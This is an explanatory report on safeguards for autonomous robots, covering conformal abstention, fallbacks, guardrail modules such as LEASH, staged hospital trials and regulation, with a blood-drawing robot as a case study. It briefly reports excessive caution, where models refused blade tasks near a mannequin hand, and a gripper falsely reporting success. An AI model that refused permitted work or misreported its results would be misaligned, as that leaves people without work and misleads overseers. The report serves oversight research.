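A robot can also abstain, declining to act and handing the case to a person. To do this, it needs a usable measure of its own uncertainty, and a model's raw confidence score is often a poor one. Conformal prediction replaces the score with a set of plausible actions that omits the right one at a known rate. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) applies this method to robots that follow written directions through a building.

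The developer first collects test cases in which the right action is known. The score for each case is one minus the probability that the model gave to the right action, so a high score means that the model did badly. The developer then chooses an acceptable miss rate α, sorts the n scores from lowest to highest, and takes as the threshold the score at position:

**k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up**

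In a new case, the set contains every action whose score is no higher than the threshold. The robot goes ahead if the set contains one action and asks for help if it contains several.

With 19 test cases and a miss rate of 10%, k is 18. If the 18th score is 0.70, the set contains every action to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%.

| The model's probabilities | Set of plausible actions | What the robot should do |
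|---|---|---|
| Left 85%, right 10%, stop 5% | Left | Go left |
| Left 55%, right 35%, stop 10% | Left, right | Ask |
| Left 29%, right 28%, back 22%, stop 21% | None | Ask |

In the last row, no action qualifies, so the ENCP method falls back on the model's first choice. The robot would go left even though the model scores that option barely higher than the alternatives. That may be acceptable in a navigation test, but a robot near a patient should ask a person for help.

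The coverage guarantee is that the set contains the right action in at least 90% of cases, if new cases arise under the same conditions as the test cases. This is an average, so it doesn't guarantee 90% for any one patient or corridor, or for the actions the robot takes without asking. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 decisions and asks about 600. The sets may miss the right action in 100 cases, and all 100 may be among the 400 decisions the robot made alone. A quarter of its unreviewed actions would then be wrong without breaking the guarantee. A buyer should ask for the error rate among those unreviewed actions.

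A route contains many decisions, and each adds a chance of error. If each of ten independent steps has a 90% chance of being covered, the chance that all ten are covered is 35%. Feliren and colleagues solve this by using the worst score from each complete route, which extends the guarantee to the whole route but makes the sets larger. For DUET, one of four navigation models they tested in unfamiliar buildings, the average set grew from 2.6 actions to 6.7, while the share of steps covered rose from 85% to 97%.

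### When conditions change

The guarantee weakens under distribution shift because the threshold was set under the old conditions. If the 19 test cases came from clear corridors, the model may score the right action below 30% in a third of smoky ones. The sets would then omit the right action a third of the time, although the documented miss rate would still be 10%. Feliren and colleagues calibrated their method in buildings the models had seen in training and tested it in new ones. Only one of six combinations of model and dataset still met the target for whole routes.

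One remedy is to enlarge the sets, which can preserve the guarantee under moderate shift, according to *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026). But the developer has to know a limit on how much the conditions can change, and a fire service rarely knows one. The robot can also cause the shift. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the guarantee may fail after an update to the control policy, because a robot that moves differently encounters different situations. A major software update therefore calls for a new calibration.

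Another remedy is to calibrate under more varied conditions. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) studied an alarm that monitors the internal activity of a vision-language-action model and warns when the robot seems likely to fail. They added runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train and calibrate the alarm. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which reflects both missed failures and false alarms and is 1 at best. On a real arm running the π0 model, the added runs raised the alarm's score from 0.41 to 0.54. An alarm that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73, because most of the runs failed. With a second model, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure. Varied calibration helps, but an alarm that performs at this level can't be the only safeguard.

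### The cost of asking too often

Asking for help more often makes a robot more successful, up to a point. Feliren and colleagues had DUET ask for help whenever it had more than a certain number of plausible actions.

| When the robot asks | Share of decisions | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 plausible actions | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 | 32.3% | 91.1% |
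| More than 1 | 68.7% | 98.8% |

The robot's first questions help the most. Between the last two rows, the robot asks more than twice as often but completes only 7.7 percentage points more routes. The helper in this experiment was a simulator that knew the whole building and made no mistakes, so a real operator would help less.

A real operator also has limited time. Suppose one person supports ten robots, each of which makes one decision a minute and asks for help with 32% of them. That comes to 3.2 questions a minute. If each takes 20 seconds to answer properly, the operator has 64 seconds of work every minute and falls further and further behind. Sinha and colleagues warn that overly cautious robots can overwhelm the people they rely on and cause delays. An organisation should first work out how many questions its staff can answer well, then reserve those questions for the actions where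 a mistake would do the most harm.

### Choosing a fallback state

If the robot can't safely continue and nobody answers in time, it has to enter a fallback state. The options include a safe stop, a modified action, a backup controller and a handover to a person. In an empty corridor, for example, stopping is usually enough. But if the robot has an instrument inside a patient, a rigid stop can cause an injury when the patient coughs, and pulling the instrument out can be worse. The right choice also changes during the procedure.

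| Stage | Danger of simply freezing | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Needle above the skin | Little | Move away from the patient and stop |
| Needle in soft tissue | The patient moves against a rigid needle | Let the arm yield to movement, then withdraw along the path of entry |
| Powered cutting tool in tissue | The tool may keep cutting | Switch off the cutter and hold the tool loosely until a surgeon takes over |
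| Clamp closed on a bleeding vessel | A power failure may open the clamp | Lock the clamp mechanically and call a surgeon |

Clinicians have to make these choices for each procedure before using the robot, just as they would compare the losses from acting and not acting.

A fallback should not depend on the part that has failed. If the camera image is unreliable, the robot can withdraw a needle by retracing the joint positions it recorded on the way in. The patient may have moved since then, so the withdrawal also needs a low force limit. Each fallback also needs a time limit. A position that is safe to hold for only 30 seconds doesn't help if the nearest surgeon is two minutes away.

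The robot should also stay in a recoverable state here, so it should begin a stage only if it has a safe fallback from every point within it. If both continuing and withdrawing require a clear view after some point in a procedure, the robot should confirm that it has one, or ask a person, before reaching that point.

### Separate guardrails or trained-in safety

The safeguards described so far deal mainly with distance, force and uncertainty. None of them would stop a robot from gently lowering a phone into a bowl of water. To prevent that, some part of the system has to recognise the objects and predict what will happen to them. Researchers disagree about whether to build this ability into the robot's main model or into a separate guardrail.

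Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping safeguards separate from the model in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a position paper published in February. They accept that safety training improves a model's typical behaviour, but with training alone, nothing outside the model prevents it from acting when it misjudges an unfamiliar situation. They also consider any single add-on too narrow. A filter that prevents collisions can't recognise a dangerous way of handing over a knife, and a language model that can recognise it is too slow to prevent collisions.

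Kim and colleagues propose a monitoring layer that assesses perception, planning and control, together with two gates. One rejects unsafe plans and sends them back, and the other corrects unsafe motor commands. The main model can't bypass either gate, and engineers can test and update each module separately.

Sinha and colleagues, writing in September 2026, call it a misconception that developers can add safety after building a capable robot. They want safety to shape the model, the hardware and the training data, which should include failures as well as successes. They describe guardrails as "a final, complementary layer" and warn that modules that work properly alone can interact dangerously when their timing or their descriptions of the scene don't match. A guardrail for a robot that does many different jobs would also need a similarly broad understanding of hazards. And no software can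 respond to a hazard that the sensors can't detect, so a robot that can't smell could serve spoiled milk.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since both recommend trained-in safety and guardrails. The harder question is whether a guardrail can be simple enough to verify and still sophisticated enough to recognise danger. The lidar detector in Perception Simplex meets only the first requirement. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent test of a guardrail that aims to meet the second.

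LEASH adds three checks to a robot arm controlled by a general-purpose AI model. The first reviews the whole task, the second reviews each proposed action, and the third reviews opening the gripper and pouring, two steps that may be irreversible. Each check uses the current camera images and a written safety policy that the main model also receives. If the second or third check rejects a step, the model has to find another way or give up the task. The researchers ran 92 simulated tasks three times each and counted the runs that caused harm or came close to it.

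| Main model | Harmful runs without LEASH | Harmful runs with LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% |

On a real robot arm, four of five models caused no harm with LEASH. But each model completed only 13 runs, so the true harm rate for those four could be as high as about 25%.

These results support using both approaches. The check on the whole task blocked only about half of the unsafe requests in simulation, and the stronger models refused the rest themselves. With GPT-6 Luna as the main model, at least 25 unsafe actions got past the second check, so the guardrail could not make up for a poor model. The experiment can't show how much the checks contributed, because the models without LEASH didn't receive the safety policy either.

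The checks also rely on the same view of the scene as the robot. With the two strongest GPT models, the first check was 81% accurate on simulated images but 67 to 73% accurate on images from the real cameras. This kind of guardrail protects against poor judgement much better than against poor perception, so the robot still needs the physical limits and an independent detector.

Zhu and colleagues first tested GPT-6 Luna for the checks, but it was slow. Each check took about 20 seconds and a task needed ten or more, which added over three minutes. They replaced Luna with decision models, which return a score instead of writing text and take 1.5 to 2 seconds per check. Runs with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol then averaged 249.3 seconds with LEASH and 245.2 without it, an increase of 1.66%. However, GPT-6 Astra safely completed fewer of the simulated tasks with the fast reviewer (81%) than with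 the slow one (88%).

A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second travels 2.4 metres in two seconds, so even a two-second delay is too long while it is in motion. Checks like these can approve an action before it starts or pause it before an irreversible step, but only fast numerical safeguards such as the stopping rule can respond in time while the robot is moving.

The tests on the real robot arm also showed excessive caution. Two tasks involved moving a blade near a mannequin's hand, which stood in for a person's. The four models that caused no harm with LEASH completed neither task, with or without it. When a phone or a power strip replaced the mannequin's arm, the models started work at once. A ward robot this cautious would rarely injure a patient, but it would also fail to put back a slipped oxygen mask.

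## Testing, supervising and regulating the robot

Every safeguard depends on assumptions about how well the robot perceives and how fast people respond, and only tests can confirm those assumptions. Because the most realistic tests can hurt someone, a hospital that wants a robot to put slipped oxygen masks back on patients without prior review should extend the robot's authority in stages.

### Five stages before unreviewed action

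| Stage | What it adds | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Rare and dangerous cases, with no patient at risk | The robot handles every listed hazard, and physical spot checks match the simulator | A later stage produces a failure that the simulator missed |
| Recorded data | Real faces, lighting and sensor noise | Misses and false alarms meet the target for each group of patients | The hospital changes a camera or its position |
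| Silent running | The ward's real base rate | The robot's errors stay within the target once someone has settled each disagreement | The robot misreads a kind of case that the recordings lacked |
| Prior review | Physical contact | Nurses catch planted errors, and the robot rarely proposes a harmful action | Nurses approve planted errors, or the robot departs from what they approved |
| Supervision | The robot's own timing | There are enough clean runs, and staff take over in time during drills | The robot injures someone, or a nurse has to prevent an injury |

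Simulation and recordings complement each other. Recordings contain real faces and mask straps, but the robot's movements can't change the scene, so recordings can't show how a small error grows once the arm acts on it. A simulator can show this, but its faces and straps are artificial.

During silent running, the robot logs what it would have done while a nurse decides and acts. The robot isn't necessarily wrong when the two disagree, so a clinician who doesn't know which judgement came from the robot should judge each disagreement using evidence such as the patient's oxygen readings. Someone should also check a random sample of hours in which neither the robot nor the nurse reported anything, because both may have missed the same problem, such as a slipped mask.

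After trials on a mannequin, the robot first touches people under prior review, with a human checking each action before the robot takes it. Once the robot works under supervision, every time a nurse steps in to prevent harm counts as a failure, even if the patient was fine, because no nurse will be watching at the next stage. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends sorting trials into safe success, safe failure, unsafe success and unsafe failure. A record of completed tasks alone would not show that the robot dragged the patient's drip line along while replacing the mask.

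Before the trial starts, the hospital should write down the conditions for returning to its previous practice, because after months of work and a large purchase, people will find reasons to treat a near miss as an exception.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the robot causes harm in a share p of cases. The chance that n independent trials all end without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, because a higher rate would probably have caused some harm by then:

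**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

After 300 trials without harm, a robot's harm rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if none ends in harm, and about 47,000 if one does.

One robot tested on 20 slipped masks a day would need about four years to reach 30,000 trials, and ten robots would need five months. Simulated trials are much faster, but they count towards the total only as far as the simulator has proved accurate for this kind of harm.

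The trials also have to be independent. If the robot replaces masks 1,000 times on each of 30 patients, and its errors depend mainly on the shape of a face or a beard, the evidence is closer to 30 trials than to 30,000, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 10%. A large total can also include few trials under some conditions. If only 300 of the 30,000 trials took place at night, the upper bound for night work is 1%.

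A robot's safety record on one task provides little evidence of its safety on another. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, cite a company's report that its Moxi robot has made more than 1.25 million autonomous hospital deliveries. If none had caused harm, the upper bound on the risk of harm would be near 1 in 400,000 per delivery, but a hospital could not use that figure to judge how safely a robot handles oxygen masks. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that an absence of recorded harm may reflect limited exposure, cautious use or chance.

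A software update weakens the evidence from earlier trials without failures, because those trials tested the old version. An update can improve average accuracy and still cause errors in a rare case that the old version handled correctly. A hospital can still rely on some of the earlier evidence if the update leaves a safeguard unchanged, such as a mechanical limit on force, but it can't assume that the new model's errors will resemble the old one's.

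The developer of a cloud model can shut it down soon after a buyer has tested it. According to *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), an article on a software vendor's blog, Google released its robot-planning model Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 in April 2026 and scheduled its shutdown for 31 August. A hospital with ten robots would have lost the model at about the time it finished its 30,000 trials. A buyer should ask how long the developer will keep the tested version running.

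The robot will face different cases at a new hospital, which may use another brand of mask, have dimmer lights or treat more confused patients who pull their masks off on purpose. The new hospital can usually skip most of the simulation, but it should repeat silent running, which takes little effort and directly measures the base rate there.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Benchmarks are standard sets of test cases that let buyers compare models before any of these stages. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's benchmark ASIMOV-2.0. Its injury scenarios are based on records from about 100 US emergency departments, and five people labeled each case.

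| Material | The model's task | Results in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 319 written scenarios | Name the likeliest injury | 92.3% correct on average for the three leading models |
| The same scenarios | Judge whether a proposed action is safe | 74% correct for top models |
| 287 generated videos | Find the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury | Gemini 2.5 Pro was within half a second in 56% of videos |
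| 164 generated images | Point only to objects that the robot's stated limits allow | Models broke the limits in 38.6 to 75% of cases |

The models were better at identifying risks in text than at recognising them in images or acting on them. With video instead of text, accuracy fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and by 40% for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged the last moment to intervene by an average of 0.75 seconds, in which a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second travels 90 centimetres. Smaller models, which are the most likely to run on the robot itself, generally did worse. The models did better with more time to reason, but that time may not be available when a robot is moving.

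These models are now more than a year old. In July 2026, Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, and Utomo reproduces the company's own scores for two newer safety tests.

| Model | Follows safety instructions | Human proximity (1 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear. An error rate of 7% is still far too high for a robot's only protection against hitting people. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes earlier models, warns that their ability to stop for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". ER 1.6 was built for robots but scored well below two general-purpose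 models, so a model's label is not a reliable guide to its performance.

ASIMOV-Agentic, the successor to ASIMOV-2.0, comes closer to testing what a hospital needs to know. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain. Google's launch posts don't include its scores, which Utomo says are in a separate technical report.

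*IS-Bench* (2025) tests whether models notice and reduce risks while they carry out household tasks in a simulator. Even leading models struggled, mainly because they failed to notice the risks. Prompting them to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks. The simulated home changes only when the robot changes it, so the benchmark doesn't test how models respond to events such as a child running into the kitchen.

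In one task in RoboRisk, the benchmark Zhu and colleagues built to test their guardrail, a cat jumps into a laundry basket just as the robot is about to drop a dumbbell into it. In another, the robot has to remember that a pan was on the heat before handing it to someone. Without the guardrail, the highest harm rate among six current models was 76.92%.

Simulated scores can mislead in either direction. The excessive caution that Zhu and colleagues saw near the mannequin's hand did not appear in similar simulated scenes, a difference they call the "Human-Presence Gap". When Google tested how well ER 2 directs another system, ER 2 scored 42.9% with a simulated robot and 60.0% with a real one. It scored 74.0% when a person operated the robot by remote control, probably because people can make up for vague instructions. A hospital therefore has to measure the gap for its own task rather than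 apply a standard correction to simulated results.

Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review of robots controlled by general-purpose models, notes that tests of the same model on the same benchmark have differed in the number of actions and the sources of task knowledge they allowed. A benchmark can help a buyer reject a model, but even a model that scores well still needs to be run silently on the buyer's own ward.

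### One supervisor, several robots

Hospitals save money on supervision mainly by having one person watch several robots. If each of three robots independently needs attention a share p of the time, the share of time when two or more need it at once is:

**3p²(1 − p) + p³**

If three robots each need attention 5% of the time, independently of one another, two or more will need it at once 0.7% of the time, or about three and a half minutes in an eight-hour shift. If each needs attention 20% of the time, this rises to 10.4%, or 50 minutes. Adding robots also increases the overlap. With ten robots at 5% each, two or more need attention at once 8.6% of the time.

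In practice, alarms coincide more often because robots share causes of trouble. A network failure, smoke or a faulty update affects all of them at once, and a busy mealtime raises the risk for each. If each of the three robots still needs attention 5% of the time, including 1% when a shared cause affects all three, the overlap doubles to about 1.5%. One robot's fault can also trigger another's, as when a robot stops in a corridor and blocks the one behind it. The worst overlaps tend to come in emergencies, when the supervisor has other things to do.

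Even a supervisor with only one alarm to answer may not be ready to take over. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that people are bad at watching for events that almost never happen. In a 2017 driving simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control of an automated car when nothing was urgent. A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second would travel about 31 metres in 25.7 seconds.

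A person who takes over from an automated system needs time to regain full control, even after reaching the controls. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over from an automated car. Stopping a robot is simpler than steering a car, but finishing its task may not be. A nurse who takes over from a robot that has half-fitted a mask has to work out what the robot was doing and whether the patient is getting oxygen.

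A hospital can measure how quickly its staff can take over from a robot by running unannounced drills during normal shifts. The robot's fallback state should stay safe for at least as long as the slowest realistic takeover, and the number of robots per supervisor should be based on the busiest hour, not the average one. If an action can't wait that long, the supervisor doesn't count as a safeguard for it.

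### Reconstructing a disagreement

Suppose the robot puts a mask back on a patient who had taken it off to vomit. The nurse says she pressed stop, and the manufacturer says she pressed it too late. An investigator needs answers to several questions to settle the dispute.

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| What did the sensors measure? | Raw images and readings, with times and any sensor faults |
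| How did the robot interpret them? | State estimate, confidence and rejected alternatives |
| Which system made the decision? | Versions of the model, settings and written instructions |
| What could the nurse see? | Her screen and alarms as they appeared, including any delay |
| What did each side do? | Commands, button presses, interventions by the runtime monitor and the arm's measured movement |
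| What was really happening? | Independent evidence, such as the patient's oxygen readings |

The written instructions matter because a single sentence can change how a model interprets a scene, as happened in the home fall-detection test. An end-to-end model may have no state estimate to log, so the investigator needs enough data to rerun the same version on the same input. The clocks must also agree, because if the robot's clock is two seconds ahead of the button's, events may appear in the log in the wrong order.

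A robot's report of success isn't enough to confirm that it succeeded. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes a gripper that reports a successful grasp while the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. It recommends recording whether the robot grasped the cup separately from whether it still holds it. A nurse's interpretation is harder to recover, because nobody logs what she saw at the bedside. She should be able to record her reasons in a few seconds, and a colleague should ask her for an account soon afterwards, before she sees the robot's record.

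Such records also show patients at their most vulnerable. The hospital can keep full records of the time around interventions and near misses, and delete most of the rest after a short period.

### Blame without control

The supervisor is easy to blame because she is the last person who could have acted. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". The supervisor takes the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers.

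In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. It alerted the safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was looking at a phone, and someone watching the road might have stopped the car. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person's constant attention during long, dull drives, and had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

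Comparing the logs with the drills is a fairer way to judge whether an operator could have prevented an injury. If the alarm sounded two seconds before the robot hurt the patient, and nurses in drills took four to nine seconds to stop the robot, no nurse could reasonably have prevented the injury. The responsibility then lies with the people who designed or approved the arrangement, even if a contract makes the operator "responsible at all times".

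Perlo and colleagues warn that highly autonomous robots make it unclear who is to blame and how victims can collect damages. Developers have an incentive to pass responsibility on. Utomo quotes Google's documentation for customers, which includes the line "it is your responsibility to maintain a safe environment around the robot". The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, gives injured people more help by treating software as a product and allowing courts to presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

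### General rules in December 2026

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

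The article doesn't generally require prior review. A robot that acts immediately under supervision can comply if the supervisor can intervene in practice. A stop button that nobody can reach in time would pass a checklist without serving the rule's purpose, so drill results are better evidence of compliance than the presence of a button.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, including some in policing and emergency services, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Medical robots also need authorisation as medical devices, and separate laws govern police robots.

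The EU Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. Autonomous mobile machines must, where relevant, let a supervisor remotely stop them or send them to a safe position. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine in a way the manufacturer didn't plan, including by changing its software, can take on the manufacturer's legal duties. A hospital should check whether this applies before retraining a robot on its own patients' data.

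Perlo and colleagues complained in 2025 that the AI Act and the machinery rules overlapped in confusing ways. The May agreement addresses this by removing machinery from the AI Act's direct scope and letting the Commission add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation. A buyer should ask the manufacturer which of these laws, and which version, it has applied to the robot.

Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) supply the technical detail. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

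| Type of robot | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial | ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Revised in 2025 |
| Personal care | ISO 13482 | 2014 edition |
| Walking and other actively balancing robots | ISO 25785-1 | Still a draft |

The industrial standard covers measures such as slowing down or stopping when a person comes close. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) turns these measures into test rules for a language model that directs a humanoid, such as limiting speed to 30% when someone is within a metre. The humanoid's camera isn't certified for safety, so the robot must stop if the camera disconnects. This rule doesn't protect against the model misreading the picture from a working camera.

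The older kind of emergency stop usually cuts a robot's power, but a robot that balances on two legs falls over without power, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a factory humanoid that receives its stop command as a message over a safety network. The robot stays upright, but its own controller now has to carry out the stop. Without a finished standard, a hospital or fire service has to ask for evidence itself that the controller will do so.

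### Authorising one robot at one site

None of these standards shows that a particular robot is ready for a particular ward. Eide and Holt propose filling this gap with permits that each cover one robot, one type of task and one site. Their company, Wybe Labs, developed the scheme, so they have a commercial interest in it.

A robot starts with a provisional permit. For a robot that works near people in an institution without physically assisting them, a full permit requires at least 400 supervised hours at the site and no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. The robot must also follow its prescribed fallback steps in at least 98% of exceptions. A minor injury or near miss automatically suspends the permit. Experience in an institution doesn't count towards work in a private home. Robots that keep learning on site are allowed less autonomy than those with fixed software.

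Automatic suspension is the most useful part, because nobody has to argue for it after an incident. The thresholds are weaker. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they haven't validated them, and 400 hours without harm would only show that the robot causes harm less often than about once every 133 hours. The limit on interventions is one in 400 hours, but a robot that needs one every 100 hours on average would still pass about 9% of the time.

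The scheme also limits autonomy by type of contact. Robots that physically assist people always need live supervision, and clinical actions are left to staff. Replacing an oxygen mask would probably fall under one of these limits. The limits protect patients while evidence is scarce, but they would remain however many trials a robot completed without incident.

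## Judging a medical robot

Eide and Holt would leave clinical actions to staff, but one robot already draws blood from patients' arms on its own. The FDA authorised the robot, Aletta, made by the Dutch company Vitestro, on 19 August 2026. Aletta is a good worked example because it acts on its own sensor readings and Vitestro has tested it on patients in a published trial.

### How Aletta draws blood

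A supervisor loads a cartridge of labelled tubes, the patient positions an arm in the blood-drawing robot, and one of them presses a button to start. Giesen (2026), Vitestro's chief medical officer and the trial's lead author, describes the sensors in *Performance, safety, and patient experience of an autonomous robotic phlebotomy device*. Near-infrared light produces a model of the arm and a starting position for the ultrasound probe. Ultrasound measures the depth, diameter and direction of each vein, including deep veins that near-infrared light can't show. Doppler ultrasound distinguishes veins from arteries by the direction of blood flow.

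The software checks whether a vein's size, depth and orientation meet fixed criteria. If no vein qualifies, Aletta doesn't insert the needle, and a phlebotomist (a person trained to draw blood) takes over. Otherwise, Aletta aims at the middle of the vein, inserts the needle, fills and mixes the tubes and applies a bandage. A draw takes about two and a half minutes. According to the FDA, the needle detaches automatically if the patient moves too much, and other sensors can pause the procedure and alert the supervisor.

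A person presses Aletta's start button before the machine scans the arm, and nobody approves the vein that the software then picks. Pressing the button is therefore not prior review, and Aletta works under supervision instead.

The Doppler check adds new evidence because it measures blood flow instead of shape. It is not fully independent of the first ultrasound image, though, because both need sound waves to reach the vessel, so poor contact with the skin could spoil both.

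### What the Dutch trial found

The trial took place in 2025 in the outpatient blood-drawing departments of three Dutch hospitals, and Giesen's team published it in *Clinical Chemistry* in 2026. epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026) gives the main figures, which are enough to calculate the number of people in each group.

| Outcome | People | Share of everyone screened |
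|---|---|---|
| No suitable vein, so no puncture | 110 | 6.3% |
| Success at the first puncture | about 1,543 | 88.5% |
| No success at the first puncture | about 90 | 5.2% |
| Total | 1,743 | 100% |

Vitestro's headline success rate is 94.5% among the 1,633 people whose arms its robot, Aletta, punctured. A buyer also needs the 88.5% figure, because a manufacturer can raise the headline rate by making the robot turn away more people. If Aletta had also turned away 50 of the 90 people it failed with, the headline rate would have risen to 97.5% even though no more people would have given blood.

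A Chinese blood-drawing robot had almost the same success rate but turned away far fewer people. *Clinical application of a fully automated blood collection robot* reports that the robot rejected only 50 of 6,016 people and succeeded with 94.3% of the 5,966 it punctured, or 93.5% of all 6,016. Staff had already excluded 164 people with tattoos or scars, and the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't prove that the Chinese robot is better. The comparison does show that robots with similar success rates among the patients they puncture can leave staff with very different amounts of work.

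The Dutch trial had no control group, so Giesen's team compared the robot with published success rates for trained US phlebotomists, which range from 93% to 97%. That comparison favours the robot if the published rates include patients with veins as difficult as those of the 110 it turned away. A fairer figure is the combined first-puncture success rate when a phlebotomist takes the patients the robot turns away. Phlebotomists typically succeed at the first attempt with 75% to 85% of patients whose veins are hard to find. If they did equally well with the 110, the combined rate would be 93% to 94%, at the bottom of the published range.

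Whether the robot is an improvement also depends on the hospital's existing success rate. Albert (2025), writing in the laboratory magazine *CAP TODAY*, reports a first-puncture success rate of about 92% at Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago, so the robot might improve on current practice there but do worse than a hospital that achieves 97%. A clinic could find out which is better for its own patients by randomly assigning them to the robot or a phlebotomist and including every patient in the results.

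The rate stayed high in groups where a robot might struggle: 92.7% among people who described their own veins as difficult, 93.4% among those aged 65 and older, and 97.4% among those with obesity. Giesen concludes that demographics make no meaningful difference and that the robot would probably perform similarly elsewhere. The trial doesn't support that conclusion for the patients it excluded. The registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2023) lists these as people who can't follow instructions, pregnant women, and people with a paralysed arm or with swelling, extensive scarring or tattoos at the inside of the elbow.

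The 94.5% is also an average over three hospitals, so one may have done worse than the others. If the hospitals had treated equal numbers of patients and two had reached 97%, the third would have had only 89.5%. A buyer should ask Vitestro for each hospital's results, lighting, staffing and software version.

The company's early figures were better than the published ones. In July 2025, Albert reported trial data showing 99% success among people with difficult veins, over six percentage points above the later result. Small early samples often produce such high figures. The definition of success also changed during the trial. According to the registry entry, blood only had to flow into the tubes in the earlier phases, while in the last phase every tube had to be sufficiently full. Buyers comparing Vitestro's figures should check which definition each one uses.

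Vitestro sponsored and funded the trial, according to the trial's entry in a Dutch public register, Onderzoek met Mensen's *Autonomous Blood Drawing Optimization and Performance Testing* (2022). Dark Daily (2026) reports that several of the paper's authors work for Vitestro and hold stock options or equity. Mayo Clinic, which hosted a US study of whether patients would accept the robot, took part in the company's $70 million funding round, according to MedTech Dive. These ties are a reason to wait for a trial by people with no financial stake in the result, though they don't make the figures wrong.

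### Harm in the trial and harm too rare to see

Adverse events followed 0.6% of blood draws and affected about ten people. All were mild, and the most common was a vasovagal reaction, a sudden drop in heart rate and blood pressure that can make a patient faint. *The Pathologist*'s "Robotic Phlebotomy Rivals Human Care" (2026) also mentions minor bruising.

None of the 1,633 people in the trial suffered serious harm. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 0.18%, or about 1 in 540, at 95% confidence. Mayo Clinic's main outpatient centre in Rochester draws blood from about 1,000 people a day. If Aletta did all of those draws, it would seriously injure nearly two people a day at that upper limit. The real rate is probably far lower, since there are few ways a blood draw can seriously injure someone. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, Vitestro would need about 18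 times as many draws as in the trial, all without serious harm.

Clinical Trials Arena reports 95% first-puncture success in earlier phases of the trial, with 609 participants. But Vitestro kept improving the robot during the trial, for instance by adding an automatic tourniquet, so those results partly come from an older version.

The most worrying silent failure may come from a step that Aletta leaves to people. Staff load the tubes into the cartridge, and the order matters because additives in some tubes can carry over into the next one. One common additive contains potassium, which can make a healthy patient's potassium level look dangerously high. A doctor could then treat a problem that doesn't exist, even though the needle went in correctly and no alarm sounded. Vitestro plans to have software confirm the order. Until then, a hospital should count labelling errors and tubes loaded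 in the wrong order along with failed punctures.

### Whether a person should check the vein first

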